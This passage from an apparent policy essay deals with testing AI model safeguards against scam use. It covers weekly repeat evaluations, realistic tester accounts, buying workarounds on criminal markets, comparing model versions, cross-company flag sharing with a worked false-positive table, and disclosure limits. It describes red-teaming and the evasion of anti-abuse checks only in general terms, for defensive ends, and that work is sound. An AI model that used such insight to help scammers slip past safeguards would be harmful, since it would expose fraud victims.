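After release, the developer can repeat a small version of the test every week, which will give a separate estimate of the half-life. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls repeat evaluations essential for tracking safeguards over time.

The accounts in these tests should look like a scammer's. They should be new, pay in an ordinary way, and have a few days of normal use behind them. Testing from staff accounts is simpler and avoids any risk of mistaking testers for scammers, but a safeguard that considers an account's age, payments and connections may treat staff accounts quite differently. If they are blocked much more often than new accounts, the safeguard is probably reacting to something about the staff accounts. The people who run the safeguard shouldn't know which accounts belong to the testers, but someone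 outside that team has to keep a list so that nobody reports the testers to the police or counts them as real scammers.

Testers shouldn't use stolen cards or hijacked accounts as scammers do, so Clymer and colleagues would have experts estimate how much easier such methods make an attack. They would also let testers buy workarounds on criminal markets, and have the developer buy any that a novice could afford. If the asking price of a workaround rises from $50 to $500, it has probably become harder to find. But every purchase pays a criminal supplier to find the next workaround. Testers can avoid this by watching prices without buying, though some listings may be fake.

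A model update can change the results even if the safeguard stays the same. Under the European code, independent evaluators get access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. By running the same cases on both, they can tell whether the model or the safeguard has changed. The model has improved if romance-scam conversations become more convincing on both versions, whereas the safeguard has weakened if more of them get through only on the released version.

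Other companies can see what the developer's tests miss. After WhatsApp's lead on the Poipet network in 2026, OpenAI passed further signals to other companies and the authorities. Sharing signals can help a great deal because scammers are a small minority of users. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are scammers, and the developer's detector catches 60% of them but also flags 1% of honest users. It would flag 600 scammers and about 10,000 honest users, so most of the people flagged would be honest, as with the bank's video checks. Now suppose a messaging platform with the same users has an equally good detector that relies on different evidence, such as how many strangers an account contacts. If the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, the users flagged by both would include about 360 scammers and only 100 honest people.

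| Accounts flagged by | Scammers | Honest users | Share who are scammers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | 600 | 9,990 | 6% |
| Both, if their mistakes are unrelated | 360 | 100 | 78% |
| Both, if half of the honest users flagged by one are also flagged by the other | 360 | 4,995 | 7% |

Banning an account only when both companies flag it makes wrongful bans much rarer, but only if the companies make different mistakes. A travelling salesman who writes to strangers in five languages, for example, may look suspicious to both. The companies can check a sample of accounts for shared mistakes before they rely on each other's flags. Requiring both flags also misses 640 of the 1,000 scammers, so a flag from one company should still be enough to start an investigation.

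Sharing creates a risk for honest users, who could lose several accounts because of one company's mistake. Companies can reduce this risk by exchanging specific items, such as web addresses and phone numbers from confirmed scams, and by checking a lead against their own evidence before they act. They should also record where each lead began. Otherwise a tip from WhatsApp to OpenAI could return through a third company and look like independent confirmation.

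### What to publish

Publishing test results helps other defenders and lets outsiders check a developer's claims, but it can also show scammers what to try. The safest things to publish are the type of safeguard, the dates of tests and updates, the attackers' budgets, the block rates, the estimated half-life and the number of honest users affected. The developer should withhold the prompts that worked, the exact thresholds, the signals that identify an account, and where testers obtained accounts. After fixing a workaround, the developer can usually describe it by type.

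OpenAI's report on the Poipet network is a fairly good model of what to disclose. It describes the false identities, the forged documents and the three stages of the scam, which helps potential victims and other companies. It does not explain how OpenAI linked the accounts or what it did to make it harder for the scammers to return. OpenAI could also have published how many banned users came back within 30 and 90 days, which would show whether the ban had worked and be of very little use to scammers. Anthropic likewise reports that it used each of its cases to strengthen its safeguards, but does not publish block rates from before and after.

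The European code takes a similar approach to secrecy. Developers publish summaries of their reports where necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercial secrets. The Commission's AI Office receives the full version. Independent evaluators can publish their findings, and the developer may not delay publication by more than 30 business days except in rare cases, such as when publication would materially increase the danger.

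A safeguard with an eight-week half-life loses about 40% of its effect in thirty business days, or about six weeks. A developer that waits until publication to fix a weakness therefore leaves it open for much of the safeguard's useful life, and scammers may find it themselves in the meantime. The developer should start on the fix the day it receives the finding, and use the delay before publication to test whether the fix works.
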